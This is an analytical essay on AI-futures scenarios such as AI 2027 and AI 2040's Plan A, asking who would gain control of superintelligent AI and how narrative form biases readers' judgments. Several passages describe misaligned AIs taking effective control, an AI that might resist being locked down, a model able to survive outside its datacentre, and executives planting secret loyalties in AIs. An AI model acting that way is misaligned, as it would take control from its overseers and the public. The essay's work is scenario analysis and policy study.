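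By then the AIs may decide much more than that. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a co-author said that people should mostly be handing decisions to the AIs by that point. He agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent enough for this, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. Rodriguez and Cox describe the decade before superintelligence as a way of keeping the transition reversible. It probably stops being reversible at the handover, because people could then take back the missiles only if the AIs let them.

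### Publishing everything except the weights

Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The weights are an exception because anyone who stole them could use the AI for harm or to speed up a secret project. The team's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), a supplement to the scenario, explains how such transparency would work.

Each company's research datacentres store the weights and some of the training data in a database that no human can read. A second database holds the code, the AIs' written reasoning and the instructions people gave them. Anyone can ask for material from this second database, and whatever leaves the datacentre also goes into a public record. Members of the public can rent computers inside the datacentres and run experiments on half-finished models, with the same access as the company's own researchers. Ordinary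 users' requests go to separate datacentres that can run approved models but can't train new ones.

The supplement also considers filtered transparency, in which researchers and government auditors work behind a security barrier and publish redacted reports. The team very roughly guesses that 47% of new algorithmic knowledge would leak to secret projects under this version, compared with 67% under full transparency. They still prefer full transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under the filtered version, a small group behind the barrier would have to notice every flaw in a company's safety case, which would put them in much the same position as the few hundred insiders in AI 2027.

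Full transparency would also spread power among companies. A developer that has to publish its algorithms can't stay far ahead for long, and it gains less from rushing to find new ones. If a government feeds its citizens propaganda through AI, they may be able to use a foreign AI that gives accurate information.

Secret loyalties would also be much harder to create. American and Chinese monitors would track each step in the training of every leading model and publish what they found, so an executive like the one in Kastner's story would leave a record. According to the supplement, the two governments could still collude to keep a secret from everyone else.

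Under this plan, legislators, judges and the public get information, but they have no direct command over the AIs and no formal veto over training. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for its politics, and the regulator said the company's model was dangerous, a court or a newspaper could look at the same evidence as the regulator. In AI 2027, by contrast, Congress has to wait for a leak to get such information.

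Information only helps people who can act on it, and the team hasn't settled how American government should change to make that possible. The options in its list of open questions, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, range from making it easier to hire technical experts to constitutional amendments that would massively restructure the government.

### How this differs from the committee

The AIs are harder to misuse in Plan A than in AI 2027, because the governments in Plan A mostly have the power to forbid things, while the committee in AI 2027 can give the AIs orders. Six members of the committee could issue an order that nearly every powerful American AI would follow. In Plan A, a president who wanted the same result would have to get several companies to retrain their models in datacentres with Chinese monitors present, and keep the retraining out of the public record.

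But the two governments could also use their power to forbid AI projects to dictate what companies build. Since they control the supply of chips, either could threaten to withhold a company's next shipment unless the company built the AI that government wanted. The main obstacle would be publicity, which matters less in a country where people can't vote the government out.

Both arrangements also protect the people in charge from each other better than they protect anyone else. In Plan A, American monitors would want to expose a Chinese attempt to plant a secret loyalty in a model that Americans use, and Chinese monitors would want to expose the reverse. But neither group would have much reason to complain if the other country's government only spied on its own people.

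### Would governments agree?

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a mostly sympathetic essay, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, doubts that governments will go this far. The employee writes that full transparency would force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system based on outside auditors seems more likely. The team acknowledges in its supplement that leading AI companies and large parts of the executive branch will probably dislike full transparency.

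Kokotajlo answers that it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. That is a reason to publish the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to happen. Alexander adds that political change tends to come in a crisis, when people adopt whatever plan is ready. This is a better argument, but the same crisis could just as easily lead a president to merge the companies under his own control, as happens in the team's other scenarios.

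A more detailed critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China would want the deal. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure that it will grow, that it would be decisive, or that Chinese leaders would believe it was decisive. China also leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but replied that the United States would then have more reason to, and the critic agreed.

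The critic and Kokotajlo disagreed about how the two governments would settle disputes. The critic argues that international agreements normally replace raw bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Plan A describes in detail how each side can ruin the other's computers, but the only earlier step it describes is the two leaders yelling at each other. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal. He said they still consider this one a significant improvement on having no deal.

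The critic replied that the lack of structure would itself put governments off. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. Nothing comparable shows that an AI project has become dangerous, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A government might also attack for other reasons. For example, China could gain by destroying both sides' computers if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. This is a serious problem for control as well as safety, because a leader who can credibly threaten to wreck a rival country's economy can demand things that have nothing to do with AI.

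Another reader, commenting in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, thought the scenario too "out there" to persuade politicians. The team had expected this objection and moved topics such as auctions for galaxies out of the main text. The scenario also rests on the premise that superintelligence is close. Alexander says that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. That understates the harm the plan would do in that case. One of his readers objected that a slowdown would delay useful inventions for nothing, and two governments would also have taken control of the world's AI chips to prevent a danger that didn't exist.

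### Could a slower race still concentrate power?

Slowing down gives institutions more time, but people could still lose influence in the meantime. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans do paid work in the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Everyone else can live very well on a citizen's dividend, which reaches $1.6 million a year per person in 2035. But people without jobs can't strike, and they depend on the government to keep paying. The team hopes that AI advisers and forecasters will help voters make better decisions, which would partly make up for the lost influence.

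Surveillance is a more immediate worry. The critic points out that the deal would give governments physical access to the computers that run almost all AI, in a world where people use AI for nearly everything. The plan lets only older models run without keeping records of what users ask, and only on limited hardware. The caps are 100,000 H100-equivalents (a measure based on a common Nvidia chip) with full privacy, 100 million with partial privacy and 100 billion with none. If companies used all this capacity, about one-millionth of it would be fully private. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

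Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries have leading AIs and the public knows less about them. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weights ban and with much more private use. Another reader thought that companies with equally capable models would compete on privacy. The critic doubted that the United States, China or the European Union cares enough about privacy for this to happen.

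A further objection, which applies to almost any plan, is that the governments in charge would prefer a similar version of Plan A without the limits on their power. They could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules, for example. The reply was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that control by several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than control by one global dictator. The reply also included the concession that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that only Plan S, the indefinite halt, might do better.

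That reply works only if democracies have real influence in the Consortium. The United States would be one such democracy if its institutions held up, but the critic doubts that China would let other democracies outvote it. Alexander describes those other democracies as observers with almost no vote, which supports the critic's doubt.

### Does the deal spread control or move it?

Plan A spreads the use of advanced AI, and the knowledge of how to build it, much more widely than AI 2027 does. But it concentrates the right to decide what anyone may build, moving it from a handful of companies to two governments, and for the hardest decisions to two leaders. Their rivalry is a real safeguard against either of them taking over the world, but it offers little protection against things they both want.

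The AIs that take over the sovereignty layer in 2040 might stop two leaders from conspiring against everyone else. But they take over only at the end of the plan. By then the governments will have had about ten years to change its terms, and they will also have influenced the AIs' values.

Until then, the public's protection comes mainly from publication. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed letting only vetted researchers see advanced work and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another replied that if someone found a way to build superintelligence cheaply, both governments would know about it and could run it in secret. Such a deal could have the same inspectors and chip limits as Plan A and still leave two governments with knowledge that nobody else had. Companies and officials have more reason to resist full publication than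 any other part of Plan A, so a deal that governments sign may well give them control without spreading it much further.

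## Whether a scenario reveals whom its authors think most likely to gain control

A committee ends up commanding the AIs in one ending of AI 2027, a chief executive does in Kastner's story, and the President probably does in Situational Awareness. These outcomes do not necessarily show whom their authors think most likely to gain control. AI 2027 partly does, because its authors were trying to predict, but the committee is among the weaker evidence of what they believe.

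### What the authors were trying to do

Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that AI 2027 and his 2021 scenario were his best attempts at guessing what would actually happen. If so, the choice of who holds power in them should be some evidence of whom he expected to gain control. A forecaster who expected a president to rule alone would have had little reason to give company executives half the seats on AI 2027's Oversight Committee.

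On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo also described AI 2027 as just one possibility among many. This is consistent with calling it a best guess, because the most likely sequence of many events can still be very improbable, just as the most likely finishing order in a ten-horse race rarely occurs.

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 team tried to write what they thought was most likely on the points they considered most important, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They then had to fill in many details that they knew were improbable. Lifland's example is that the AIs in the story come to value for their own sake things that help with almost any goal, like knowledge and influence. He recalled giving that outcome perhaps 10% or 20%, but any other specific goal would have looked unlikely too.

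A reader can take the US government's growing role in AI 2027 as something its authors expected. The joint committee is a more specific claim. The team may have thought it clearly more likely than a President giving orders alone, or may have picked it from several arrangements that seemed about equally likely.

AI 2027 also doesn't always depict the most likely event for each month. Lifland pointed out that if a crazy event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely option will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). The team tried to avoid making the story too normal, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more crazy events. This matters for control because a coup may also be unlikely in any given month, so a writer working month by month could leave it out every time and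 depict a world in which nobody attempts one.

AI 2027 gives one company, OpenBrain, a lead that its authors had come to doubt by the time they published. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when, as he remembers it, OpenAI was probably ahead, and the team assumed that one company would stay ahead. Closer to publication, they began to think that several companies might be level, but they kept OpenBrain's lead because a big change would affect the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could probably have foreseen this.

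He also expects a close race to make concentration of power at least a bit less likely, because different companies would write the instructions for different AIs. A government with a favourite company could still let it crush the others. So the story kept an assumption that directly affects who gains control, even after its authors had started to doubt it. The estimates of computing power were much easier to adjust late, so they are probably a better guide than the plot to what the team believed in April 2025.

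### What the order of the endings shows

The race ending, which the team wrote first and thought most plausible, is the best evidence in AI 2027 that the authors expected the AIs to win. Lifland thinks they made the AIs misaligned probably because that was already the team's median view, and he says he is confused about the chance that alignment goes well. The race ending may therefore reflect what the authors already believed more than what they learned by writing it.

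The committee wins in the slowdown ending, which the team wrote afterwards to show how humans might stay in control. Lifland gave AXRP two other reasons for having two endings, neither of them about how likely a committee is to win. A single ending might have made the team seem more confident than it was, and showing both outcomes might appeal to more people.

The AI 2027 team tried for a while to write a good ending in which humans succeed even if slowing down for two or three months isn't enough to solve alignment. They struggled to make it realistic because it required difficult geopolitical assumptions. The good ending they published is therefore a guess about who rules if humans stay in control and alignment takes only a few months. If alignment takes years, somebody else could easily be in charge, such as the two governments that enforce the slowdown in AI 2040.

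The guess is narrower still because both endings branch off in October 2027, when OpenBrain is already ahead and the Oversight Committee already exists. A chief executive like the one in Kastner's scenario would have made the AIs loyal to himself in August. A President who wanted sole command might never have agreed to a committee with executives on it. The slowdown ending can't include those futures, however likely they seemed at the beginning of the year.

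### The most likely path and the most likely winner

Even an honest best guess can feature an actor who probably won't gain control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster considers only futures in which humans stay in control and divides them into eleven paths.

| Who gains control | Paths | Probability of each path | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 1 | 20% | 20% |
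| Chief executive | 4 | 8% | 32% |
| President | 3 | 10% | 30% |
| Broad sharing of power | 3 | 6% | 18% |

If the forecaster can write only one story, she should arguably write about the committee, since its path is twice as likely as any other. But a chief executive gains control in 32% of these futures and a President in 30%, both more often than the committee. The chief executive does well because he could gain control in many ways, though no single one is very likely. He might plant a secret loyalty, exploit a vague Spec, use AI advice to dominate politics, or make the government dependent on his company's services.

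In general, an actor's total probability is the sum over every path that leads to that actor:

P(actor gains control) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + … + P(path n)

A scenario describes one term of this sum. The total can't be smaller than that term, so the committee in the example has at least a 20% chance. Real scenarios are too detailed for this minimum to be useful. AI 2027 specifies months, vote counts and shares of computing power, so the probability of its exact path, and therefore the minimum, is tiny.

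Which path is most likely also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the future. Suppose she splits the committee's 20% path into two equally likely ones, according to whether the President can overrule the other members. Each now has a 10% chance, the same as each of the President's paths, so the committee no longer has the most likely path, even though its total chance is still 20%.

An author who writes a scenario one period at a time, choosing the most likely event at each step, can miss the most likely path overall. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the government steps in, after which events can go three equally likely ways, each with an overall probability of 20%. If the government doesn't step in, one continuation has a 90% chance, which gives it an overall probability of 36% (90% of 40%). The author would have the government step in and end up with a 20% story instead of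 the 36% one.

The same example shows the effect of an October starting point. Suppose that starting with a working committee rules out three of the chief executive's paths, two of the President's and two that lead to broad sharing, and leaves the other paths as likely as before. The remaining paths add up to 44%. Rescaled to 100%, they give the committee about 45%, the President 23%, the chief executive 18% and broad sharing 14%. The forecaster can now honestly say that the committee is the most likely winner without having changed her mind about anything.

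None of this shows that the AI 2027 team ranks the actors in the table's order. Its members may well think a committee is more likely than a chief executive to gain control. The slowdown ending would look much the same either way.

### What the team has said in numbers

The AI Futures Project team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive gains control range from 2% to 20%, assuming AIs don't take over. The 32% in the example is well above even the highest of these estimates.

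It is harder to say whether a chief executive is the most likely to gain control. At 2%, he could be the most likely only if no other outcome had more than 2%, so there would have to be at least 49 others. He could quite easily be the most likely at 20%, for instance if five other outcomes had 16% each. Members of the same small team might therefore disagree about who is most likely to gain control. The team gives no figures for presidents or small groups, and AI 2027 gives none for the committee.

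The story that accompanies the 2% to 20% estimate shows that who wins in a scenario can be only loosely connected to whom its team expects to win. The team published a detailed account of a chief executive's victory, though no member put the chance of such an outcome above 20%. The team included his hunger for power "out of completeness". A reader who assumed that each scenario showed the outcome the team expected would have concluded in April 2025 that it expected a committee to gain control, and in October that it expected a dictator. More likely, the team just wanted to look at another possibility.

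### Evidence from tabletop exercises

The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 are too few to estimate each actor's chance of gaining control. An actor with a 5% chance of winning each game would win none of the 25 about 28% of the time. Organisers also change the setup, so the results aren't directly comparable. With enough games played under the same setup, each actor's share of the wins could in principle provide the estimate. It would cover all the paths by which the actor won, whereas a single story follows only one.

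In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of the team's exercises. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which his character became more capable, including at training its successors. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. This limitation should make the AI look weaker than it would be. But whoever plays the US government is also one person standing in for thousands, so it isn't obvious which side the format favours.

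Adler began one of the team's exercises by rolling dice. In another, the person playing the AI drew its goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. If the organisers make misaligned goals more common in that range, AIs will presumably take over more often, so a count of AI victories would partly reflect the organisers' opinion about alignment.

One participant reported opposite results from two AI Futures exercises. In one, the US executive branch was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power, while the remaining players behaved as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and nothing to offer an American government and company that didn't care about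 the danger. It couldn't persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

This is some evidence that the United States is better placed than China to bring about a pause. But the player who decided how frightened Brazil would be may have shared the organisers' view of American power. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, although it had little time because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. There were also only two games, and goals were drawn at random, so luck could explain much of the difference.

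The game with a worried China also produced a power struggle inside an American AI company. The AIs partly wanted to follow their Spec, which required them to put principles such as human rights first and then obey the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. So it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. While trying to win, the players found that formal authority could differ from effective control. That finding is probably more useful than knowing which side won, because it gives a real company something to check.

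Academics have explored similar questions with an older set of games, Intelligence Rising. They have been developing it since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its players act as government leaders and company executives. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. They highlighted the destabilising effect of AI races on the world and the importance of international cooperation in avoiding catastrophe. A race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally.

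The pattern of companies telling governments one thing and doing another fits the stories in which officials command an AI project without knowing what its AIs are doing, but we can't infer from it who wins. The findings are also dated. All 43 games took place before October 2024, so the players had to imagine AI agents and how governments would respond to them. Since then, people have used such agents and governments have had to respond.

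### Does the list of roles fix the answer?

The clearest case is a series of exercises by RAND, an American research organisation, about the day after a crisis involving AGI. Participants play the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend what the President should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario from the series. No participant plays a chief executive, a Chinese leader or an AI, so such actors can cause the crisis but can't outmanoeuvre the officials.

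The role list suits RAND's purpose, which was to help the US government prepare. But the exercises can't be evidence that the US government will be in charge, because RAND assumed from the start that the government's decision is the one that matters.

A more varied list of players limits who can win a game but doesn't determine who will. In the AI Futures game with a worried and competent China, the organisers had strengthened China, and it still lost. Leaving an actor out matters more than strengthening one. In a game for government leaders and company executives, a legislature or a court can affect events only if a facilitator or another player brings it in, so it means very little if Congress never wins. Organisers could test how much the list matters by running the same crisis again with a seat for Congress or for the company's board. An outcome that recurred with several different lists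 would be much better evidence than one that recurred with the same list.

### Scenario sets that leave control open

Some authors avoid picking a winner by writing several scenarios in which control varies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built five core scenarios around two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. AI-automated research either leads quickly to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and narrower systems take their place. Advanced AI is developed either by a single dominant actor or by several competing ones. Each scenario has a section on its assumptions and two possible continuations, for a total of ten endings.

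If a reader gave each of the ten endings a 10% chance, some combinations of variables would look likelier merely because CFG wrote more about them. Two variables with two values each allow four combinations, which five scenarios can't cover equally. Adding a sixth scenario would shift all the probabilities even if nothing in the world had changed.

The same applies to a 2025 RAND study of how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations. It has eight scenarios and looks at how the United States could benefit or suffer from centralised or decentralised development and ownership of AGI.

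These sets still make assumptions about control. RAND judges outcomes by their consequences for the United States. By that measure, a future in which the President rules through AI could look about as favourable as one in which an American chief executive does, although the two differ considerably in who is in charge.

CFG's concentration variable gives the number of leading developers but not who they are, so a dominant company, a government project under the President and a joint committee would all be classed as centralised. The variable also describes the development of AI, which can differ from control over it. In the race ending of AI 2027, a single American project builds the leading AI, but no human controls it. AI 2040 has many developers, but only two governments set the limits.

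CFG's claims about causes are probably a better guide to its beliefs than the number of endings of each type. For example, it thinks that open-weight models prevent power from becoming concentrated but require strong defences against misuse. Readers can check such claims against evidence, and the claims would be just as informative if CFG had written more or fewer scenarios.

### The scenarios compared

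The table lists the main scenarios, the kind of claim each one makes, and who ends up with which kind of power. Where the authors judge likelihood in words instead of giving a number, the last column includes that judgement.

| Scenario | Kind | Formal authority | Effective control | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Prediction | Oversight Committee and national governments | Misaligned AIs | No figure; seemed most plausible to the authors |
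| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Prediction, if humans stay in control | Oversight Committee | Oversight Committee | No figure |
| Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project | Exploration | Oversight Committee, later the President | Chief executive | 2% to 20% for any chief executive becoming dictator, if AIs don't take over |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Prediction from changed assumptions | US government, leading a world government | US government on Earth, through an aligned AI; a treaty AI enforces the division of space | No figure; most likely given the author's assumptions |
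| Situational Awareness | Prediction and argument | US government, with the President at the top | Whoever the government puts in charge | The author calls a government project inevitable |
| Apex AI story by 80,000 Hours | Illustration | Oversight Council | Executives of two companies | Offered as an illustration |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Recommendation | US and Chinese governments | Many companies, within limits that both governments set; increasingly the AIs from about 2040 | "Plausible enough to aim for" |
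| CFG and RAND sets | Exploration | Varies | Varies | No ranking |

Governments hold all or much of the formal authority in every single-story row. This suggests fairly strongly that these authors expect Washington to get involved, especially as Lifland says the AI 2027 team tried to get that point right. But the rows aren't independent, because Kastner's story and the one about competing AIs both reuse the OpenBrain setting from AI 2027, and their authors worked with the AI 2027 team.

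The authors agree much less about effective control, and only one row of the table has a number. A reader can infer that the AI 2027 team thought AI takeover was the more plausible continuation from October 2027, and that every member thinks a chief executive is unlikely to become a dictator even if AIs don't take over. Ranking committees, presidents and chief executives by how likely they are to gain control would require probabilities that these scenarios don't include.

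An actor who never wins in these scenarios may still have a chance. Congress doesn't gain effective control in any row, though AI 2027 allows that the committee might eventually hand over its power. AI 2027 explains why Congress has little role until then. If a scenario doesn't explain this, its author may have thought Congress couldn't win, or may have been writing about something else.

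## How the story form affects which actors seem plausible

Most AI scenarios don't say how likely each actor is to gain control, so readers have to judge for themselves, and a story is a poor basis for that. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, but details also make it convincing. Psychologists have measured this effect, including in professional forecasters.

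### What the experiments found

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

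Any future that contains both events also contains a suspension, so the pair can't be more likely than the suspension alone:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Tversky and Kahneman, who published the study in 1983, call this error the conjunction fallacy. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. This matches how people read scenarios better than showing them both versions would, since someone reading about a coup rarely stops to estimate the chance of a coup without the story. The forecasters' estimates were more than three times as high for the detailed version, but both groups still thought a break very unlikely.

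The effect was smaller when another group of forecasters considered American oil consumption. They gave a 30% drop a 0.22% chance, which rose to 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic increase in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that the effect was smaller because a large drop in consumption already brings high prices to mind. If so, a scenario should change readers' minds most when it describes a way to gain power that they would not have thought of, such as Kastner's chief executive making his company's AIs secretly loyal to him.

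Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another of their studies, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might conclude about him. Half saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and the rest saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The longer statement must be less likely, because it rules out every other motive, such as revenge or self-defence. But 50% of the students who saw it ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the shorter one.

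Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record for the team. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

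That last result is awkward for scenario authors, who work hard on their explanations. A reader may find the Oversight Committee plausible more because he has just pictured it voting than because of the footnotes. But students' guesses about an election and a football team are weak evidence about how adults respond to a long forecast, and the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record.

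Scenario writers can also mislead themselves. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 blog post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that writing a scenario in great detail might lead its author to overestimate how likely it is, because scenarios nobody has written are harder to imagine.

Adding more scenarios can also lead people to assign probabilities that total more than 100%, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes scenario exercises in which this happened to political experts as they spelled out more of the possibilities. Someone who has read several AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake, and might give the committee a 40% chance of gaining control, a chief executive 30%, a president 35% and the AIs 50%, for a total of 155%. Dividing each figure by 1.55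 brings the total back to 100% and the committee down to about 26%, but it leaves Congress at zero, where it started because it had no story of its own.

### How readers can correct for this

How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when a question is about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group than the first. When students were asked how many of 100 particular men fit each description, only 25% made this error. That fell to 11% when they also had to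 say how many of the 100 were over 55.

A reader of AI 2027 can use this method by imagining 100 futures in which humans keep control of superintelligent AI. The reader first estimates how many of them give the government a formal role in the leading project, then in how many of those it shares command with company executives, and then in how many of those the executives still have a vote two years later. No estimate can be larger than the one before it, so readers can see how much of their confidence in the committee came from expecting Washington to get involved.

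Training also helps forecasters. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a short course on avoiding common biases during four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, measured by the Brier score, which penalises forecasts according to how far they are from what happened. The improvement was modest, and it came on questions that were answered soon enough to score the forecasts, which nobody can yet do for forecasts about who will control superintelligence.

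### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

If each step in a ten-step story has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a 35% chance. Even at 95% per step, it has only a 60% chance. A reader who checks the steps one at a time finds each one reasonable, and so feels that the ending is reasonable too.

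Citing research for every step doesn't remove the problem. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast episode about AI 2027, Jessica remembers high-school policy debates in which one team argued that everyone would die if a law didn't pass, and the other argued that everyone would die if it did. Both teams had academic papers to support each step of their argument.

Multiplying the steps can also give a figure that is too low. Each 80% has to be the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps happened. A government frightened enough to create an oversight committee is also more likely to force rival companies to merge, so multiplying separate estimates of the two events understates the chance of both. The 11% is also the chance of only one path, and the actor who wins at the end of it may have other ways to win.

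Stories also make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, they favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A chief executive's coup might fail because an engineer reveals it, a rival's AI detects it, a judge issues an order that disrupts it or his own AI turns on him. If there are eight such obstacles, each with an independent 10% chance of stopping him, there is a 57% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9⁸). But an author who considers them one by one will decide each time that the obstacle probably doesn't stop him, and will write a coup that succeeds.

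Stories leave out disruptions in the same way, and Lifland acknowledged that this happens with crazy events. The AI 2027 team's examples include a market crash and a war over Taiwan. A crash would give investors and creditors influence over OpenBrain, and a war would give generals influence over it, so a story without these events leaves all three groups with very little to do.

### Motives, votes and deadlines

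None of these experiments was about who controls AI, so applying them to the actors in a scenario is an inference. The closest match is the Mr P. study. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an action seem more likely when it explains the action well, is fairly likely itself and isn't obvious. The excuses for a coup in AI 2027 arguably meet all three conditions. An executive fears that the President will make the AIs loyal to himself, so the executive considers acting first. This motive takes one sentence to explain, and most readers probably wouldn't have thought of it.

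A court or a legislature is much harder to write about in this way. A court waits for someone to bring a case, several judges may hear it, and the losing side appeals. Congress has 535 members who want different things. Markets are harder still, because a change in price can ruin a company without anyone deciding to. An author can describe a chief executive's plans and worries, but resistance from Congress tends to be reduced to a line like "Congress sends subpoenas". This probably makes rule by one person seem more likely than it is, and shared or blocked power less likely. One person may really be able to act faster than Congress, but a story in which he does would feel convincing even if he couldn't.

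The invented company creates a different distortion. Kokotajlo and colleagues had a fair reason for making up OpenBrain, which was to avoid singling out a real company. But as a result, AI 2027 names only one American company. The others, which they imagine as three to nine months behind, are "trailing" companies that lobby, fail and later sell their computers as a group. If the story had followed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI by name, readers would have been more likely to ask why none of them overtook the leader or went to court.

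Max Harms complained that AI 2027 is too quick to assume a single leading company. The AI 2027 team answered that most industries have a technological leader, and that AI research will speed up so much that even a small lead becomes a large gap in ability. This is a good reason to expect some company to be ahead at any given moment, but a weaker reason to expect the same company to stay ahead from January to October, because the lead could easily change hands before research speeds up. In the later scenario that names the rivals, one of them, Elaris, ends up running the American project. That scenario also cuts OpenBrain's lead to one month, so naming the rivals doesn't fully explain the different outcome.

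Because AI 2027 branches at a committee vote in October 2027, the ten people who vote look decisive. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, called this a very "neat" understanding of power, in which two random people determine the fate of the universe. She also objected that the President, the chief executive, China and the public each behave as a single coherent unit, though she admitted that she was overstating this and being a little unfair. Votes do sometimes settle things, but this one follows a leak, public anger and months of decisions about who may know what, and by then the whistleblower may have done more to determine the result than any committee member.

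A plot may also need a powerful actor to do less than some readers would expect. In AI 2027, humans regain control when Agent-4, the strongest actor in the story, lets researchers lock its shared memory without fighting back. The researcher Wei Dai asked why it would do this, since it handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could presumably tell that the researchers had caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had considered it before publication but left the story unchanged because he could think of several explanations. For example, Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee might decide out of its sight. He added that readers could also take the point as an objection to the slowdown ending.

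The timetable probably matters more than any of this. In AI 2027, AIs go from roughly matching a good research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess, but say it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. At the fastest pace, the change would take about ten weeks, and hardly any institution could respond. At the slowest, it would take about five years. Americans would elect a president in 2028 and a new House of Representatives in both 2028 and 2030, and a lawsuit filed at the start could reach the Supreme Court. Congress looks irrelevant in the story partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues had to choose one speed, and not only because of their views about Congress.

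### July 2027 with Congress acting

In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because the President already supports OpenBrain. Legislators play no part in this. The same months could go differently:

*In May, OpenBrain fires a safety researcher for fear that she might become a whistleblower, so she becomes one. She tells the staff of a House committee that the company has a model that could probably survive on its own outside the building. The committee's chair, who has been wondering why OpenBrain's defence contract keeps changing, gets a unanimous vote to subpoena the chief executive. He testifies in June. Most of the hearing is closed, but the public learns that OpenBrain is holding back an AI that it considers dangerous. When the other companies ask for regulation in July, the chair already has a bill. Legislators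 attach it to the annual defence budget, which the President doesn't want to veto. From September, OpenBrain can't use a new model for AI research until testers who report to Congress have examined it. Agent-4 finishes its training and waits.*

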